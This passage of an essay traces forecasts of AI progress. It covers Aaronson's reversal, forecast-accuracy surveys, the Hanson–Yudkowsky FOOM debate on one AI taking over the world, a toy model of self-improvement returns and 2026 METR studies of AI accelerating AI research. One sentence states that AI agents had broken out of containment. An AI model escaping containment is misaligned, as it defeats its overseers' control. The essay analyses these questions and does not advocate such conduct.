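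The two men discussed the question again in a 2009 podcast, where Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that AI might be thousands of years away. Taken literally, this should have worried him more than it did, because spreading the probability evenly over the exponent, from ten years to ten thousand, puts a third of it within the first hundred years.

Aaronson recognised the mistake himself in *On being wrong about AI*, in December 2023. He had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change, but not from those who expected things to stay much the same. In his defence, he said that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Nobody did, and engineers instead built AI by making neural networks bigger, which neither man had foreseen.

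By 2026 he had stopped defending himself. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he recalled that sceptics twenty years earlier used to say they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both had since happened. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong.

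Two months later, at a dinner in California, a guest asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson told the guest not to be sure of such things any more. He woke the next morning to news of the proof, as he relates in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, AI had also settled a question about quantum computing that he and a colleague had posed in 2009, as he reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

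AI then began to answer the easier questions that Aaronson had thought must come before P versus NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. That question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson raised his confidence that P and NP differ only from 95 to 96 per cent, but his view of how soon a proof might come changed more. OpenAI went on to prove exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size, a problem he had never expected to be much easier than P versus NP. A day after his first post, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

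His 2008 argument had therefore failed twice. Engineers built powerful AI without first answering the easier questions about intelligence, and the AI then answered many of the easier questions in his own field.

### How the forecasts fared

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. More than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when the forecaster made it, and the experts' dates were much like the amateurs'. These findings support Yudkowsky's low opinion of such forecasts.

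A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, showed how little basis the experts had for their forecasts. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than a similar group had estimated the year before. When they were asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, their date was 2116, 69 years later.

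Hanson quantified the old-timer view in 2012 by asking a few researchers with about twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human ability their own specialties had covered in that time. They said 5 to 10 per cent. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Schank died in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the part of his forecast about his own lifetime came true. The part about his grandson's lifetime now looks very unlikely to. The promise he made to reporters in the 1970s and 1980s, which both he and Yudkowsky came to regard as careless, may have been wrong by only a few years.

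Kurzweil did better than most of the people who thought him naive, and he did it by extending trends in hardware. Yudkowsky had rejected this method in his reply to Aaronson, writing that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would be no use for predicting when AI would arrive. Norvig commented under Aaronson's 2023 post that many of Kurzweil's predictions still seemed wildly optimistic to him, but they had proved more accurate than his own, so he trusted them more. This is a gap in Yudkowsky's rule, because someone who doesn't know how a thing will work can still have a useful trend to go by.

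Most of the errors have also been in the same direction, with forecasters expecting too little progress. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, had done about as badly as the public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. Wider intervals would have made such misses less embarrassing, but these forecasters mainly needed to raise their central estimates.

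Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has kept its own forecast fairly wide. *The Problem* says that MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a much more definite forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Every author expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the earliest forecast among them gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

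## From large and small innovations to the FOOM debate

In Hanson's old-timer view, forecasting AI means counting the small innovations still to come. Yudkowsky thought a few large discoveries mattered far more, and cited human evolution as evidence in the post.

### The argument from evolution

Some pessimists think that each step towards human-level intelligence requires exponentially more computing power or programming time than the last. Yudkowsky replied that the history of the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) "seems to strongly contradict" this, because evolution got from ape to human quickly with only blind mutation, random recombination and selection without foresight.

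Some rough dates illustrate the argument. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and the human line split from the chimpanzees' only six or seven million years ago. If ten equal steps led from the first brains to ours, and each took twice as long as the one before, the tenth would have taken half of the whole period, or over 250 million years. If the tenth step was the one from ape to human, it took little more than one per cent of the period.

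This assumes that the last step was at least as big as the earlier ones, though nobody has a unit for measuring them, and that evolution worked on brains at a steady rate. It also leaves out that evolution began the last step with apes that could already see, climb, remember and keep track of their rivals. AI researchers in 2008 could build little of that, so even if the last step was short, they still had most of the earlier ones to take.

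Hanson said he didn't see who had made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. He had a point, because the old-timer view needs only a large number of small innovations, not exponential costs.

In the comments, Yudkowsky argued against Hanson's view by pointing out that people can design machines they never evolved to build. If there were no "deep keys" to intelligence, he said, we would have gained our advantage over other animals by slowly evolving swords, then guns. He thought AI researchers were stuck where evolution had been before humans, doing a lot of work for each special-purpose system, and had wrongly concluded that general systems were out of reach.

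Evidence from language models has since been mixed. If engineers keep the training method fixed, each equal percentage cut in prediction error takes the same multiple of computing power, so the computing power needed does rise exponentially. But the same method produces many different abilities without separate work on each. These results fit Yudkowsky's point about deep keys much better than his point about the resources required.

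### A few big ideas or thousands of small ones

Hanson replied that human behaviour may need many small innovations plus a few big ones. Our ape ancestors might have had the small ones and leapt ahead once they got a missing big one. AI researchers might have all the big ideas but only a few of the small ones, in which case the leap in human evolution would not be evidence that AI will make a similar one.

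Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson was playing devil's advocate. He found it very odd to suppose that researchers already had every major insight when he couldn't find anyone who understood the basics of reflectivity. But Hanson's suggestion was closer to the truth than it sounded, because researchers already knew how to train layered neural networks. They still lacked the hardware, the data and some important inventions, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models.

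Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since at least September 1998. Hanson argued on a mailing list that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was plainly not so. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) by citing a new study by the biologist Allen Orr, who had found that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential curve, with many small mutations and a few large ones. On such a curve, the largest fifth of the mutations account for about 52 per cent of the total effect. If ideas in AI were distributed in the same way, a few large ones would matter a great deal, but the rest would still be necessary.

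Hanson's test gives a similar result today. The basic recipe for a language model fits on a page, but someone who had read only that page could not build a model to rival those of the leading companies, because their staff have learned many tricks that aren't on it.

In the post, Yudkowsky estimated what AI needed by revising a list from John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. McCarthy had asked for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky removed the Manhattan Project because he thought Friendly AI was too sensitive to involve so many people, and guessed that another 1.5 Maxwells and 0.2 Faradays would make up for it. The companies that built modern AI relied on huge projects instead, and now spend several times the cost of the Manhattan Project each year.

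A commenter called bambi thought Yudkowsky was relying on too many things going well at once. Bambi listed nine possibilities, including that Bayesian reasoning applied more widely than it seemed, that few breakthroughs remained, that a full theory and then a program would follow easily, and that the program would run on affordable hardware. The last was that the AI would have powers that people would be too stupid to recognise. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance, all nine would come true only 4 per cent of the time.

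Yudkowsky answered that an observer of early life could have used the same reasoning to prove humans impossible. Bambi replied that the observer would first have seen brains improve for hundreds of millions of years, and would have called humans unlikely to appear within hours, not impossible. This is a fair answer about speed. But the list of uncertain requirements is a good argument only if every requirement is necessary, and some were not. Engineers built powerful AI without a full theory and without Bayesian reasoning as Yudkowsky understood it.

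Another commenter accepted that sudden jumps happen but said they follow a long build-up. Eyes and flight each evolved several times, when slowly improving animals reached a "sweet spot" where a new design became advantageous. Computers and atomic bombs also took enormous incremental work, and people foresaw both. Ada Lovelace sensed what general-purpose computers could do long before anyone could build one. The commenter argued that if AGI were near, researchers should be able to describe it in more detail than "it uses Bayesian reasoning", and practitioners such as Thrun should be able to sense it.

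One reader responded by quoting a remark attributed to Einstein in 1932, that there was no indication nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. Physicists ran the first chain reaction ten years later. Deep learning also built up over half a century, but most of the experts who should have seen it coming did not.

Other readers thought Yudkowsky gave brains too much credit for civilisation. One pointed out that people with modern anatomy had lived for about 150,000 years before they began to behave in modern ways. Archaeologists have since found earlier signs of art and symbols, so the delay was shorter. A commenter called poke credited changing environments, new tools and contact between previously isolated cultures for the progress from swords to guns. Caledonian, another regular, stressed inherited culture and population size, and thought human history left open the possibility that steady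 gains need exponential growth in something, such as the number of people.

Yudkowsky conceded that human development was a poor guide to general intelligence, but said that few readers could follow him if he argued from theory alone. Culture can't fully explain human achievements, since no number of chimpanzees would build a space shuttle. But if culture explains most of them, the change in the brain that made culture possible may have been quite small, and human achievements don't show what one isolated mind could do.

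### The debate of late 2008

In their posts that November and December, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues mainly debated whether one AI could pull far ahead of everybody else. They used "foom" to mean a single AI's very fast rise from modest to overwhelming ability through improving itself. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought an AI might grow within a few weeks, largely by internal means, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world.

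Hanson argued from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another such jump, perhaps set off by brain emulations, might cut the doubling time to a month or less. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier jumps, because other people copied its methods, bought its products and hired its workers. Hanson expected the same of AI. He also thought that much of intelligence lay in accumulated knowledge, which comes from many people who can trade it, and he liked Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense facts into a database since 1984.

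Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated AIs as "black boxes", much like human workers except cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to ask what would happen if someone enlarged the mind inside, redesigned it or ran it faster. A hundred researchers working for a hundred years can do things that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a week, which sounds short to a person, a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 operations one after another.

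Much of this was already present in May. Hanson had doubted that a single computer could improve itself so fast, the two had disagreed over large and small insights, Yudkowsky had drawn on human evolution, and bambi had mocked a comparison between AI and a nuclear reaction. The debate added Hanson's history of growth, Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes, and his emphasis on the speed of thought. It also focused much more on whether other people would share the gains. In May, only the commenter who wrote about sweet spots had raised this, predicting that any powerful system would have many rivals at similar stages.

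In December, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky examined the reasons for his own beliefs. On a walk that left him exhausted, he asked himself how much of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty", but he reported no figure. The answer matters for foom because one machine might find a few large insights on its own, while thousands of small ones would probably be scattered among many organisations.

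The two met for a live debate on the same subject at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, in June 2011.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky put the question in terms of returns. He asked how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the next round of improvement yields more or less. He reviewed evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer hardware, and proposed that each side write down its expected returns as a curve that people could check against history.

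A toy model shows how much depends on the curve. Let *I* be a system's ability, starting at 1, and let it grow at a rate of *I^k*. The number *k* sets how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. These figures are only an illustration:

| Time | *k* = 1/2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

With *k* = 2, ability becomes infinite at time 1. No real system could do that, so something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the growth first. At time 0.5, though, the three systems are close enough that someone with rough measurements might not be able to tell them apart.

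Yudkowsky had used the *k* = 2 curve in 2008. He imagined that computers get faster by a fixed percentage for each year of engineers' thought. If the engineers are emulations running on those computers, doubling the speed gives them two years of thought in every calendar year. Speed then grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Hanson objected to relying on abstractions that nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers was no better tested.

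The value of *k* also affects whether a leader pulls away. Suppose two labs follow the same curve without sharing anything, and one starts out 10 per cent more capable. By time 0.9, its lead has shrunk to 7 per cent if *k* is 1/2 and stayed at 10 per cent if *k* is 1. If *k* is 2, it is eleven times as capable as its rival. Hanson could therefore be right about shared growth either because returns are modest or because ideas spread between labs quickly enough to keep them level.

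### AI starts to speed up AI research

By 2026, researchers could look for this feedback in real companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many tests. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

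METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. The result still surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

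That doubling may reflect a tenfold increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both training computation and better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold. So the feedback is real, but other limits keep most of the extra labour from speeding up progress.

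The cause is still in dispute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling of the pace to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models drove that acceleration and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. If so, one large idea gave each company a single boost, which fits Yudkowsky's view of insights but isn't evidence that AI is improving itself. METR thinks that other factors probably mattered in late 2025 but that AI explains most of the pace since then. Outsiders can't check its reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

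A second METR study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), examined the first stage of training at OpenAI, in which language models learn to predict text. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham used OpenAI's figures for the "loss", or prediction error, of 13 models on company code that the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

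This is striking, but it doesn't identify a cause either. gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten. Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which adds much of a model's practical skill.

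Neither study found anything like foom. Anthropic's acceleration took a year, at a company with many researchers and a lot of hardware. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". No single system is leaving all the others behind, either. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and both are falling.

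The commenter who wrote about sweet spots in 2008 came closest to describing this. They imagined teams of people and software that were good at improving their own tools, with the software gradually taking over until the people were no longer needed. Several such teams would compete, and each would speed up for a while before running into new limits.

Nobody knows where those limits are. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI adds research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks the recent doubling refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out the extra labour. But the shortage could still limit research later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times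 faster.

Hanson's forecast of shared growth relied on innovations leaking from one organisation to another. The METR assessment exposes this as a weakness, since Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals are keeping up for now, but a small lead could become very large if returns are steep and companies get better at keeping secrets.
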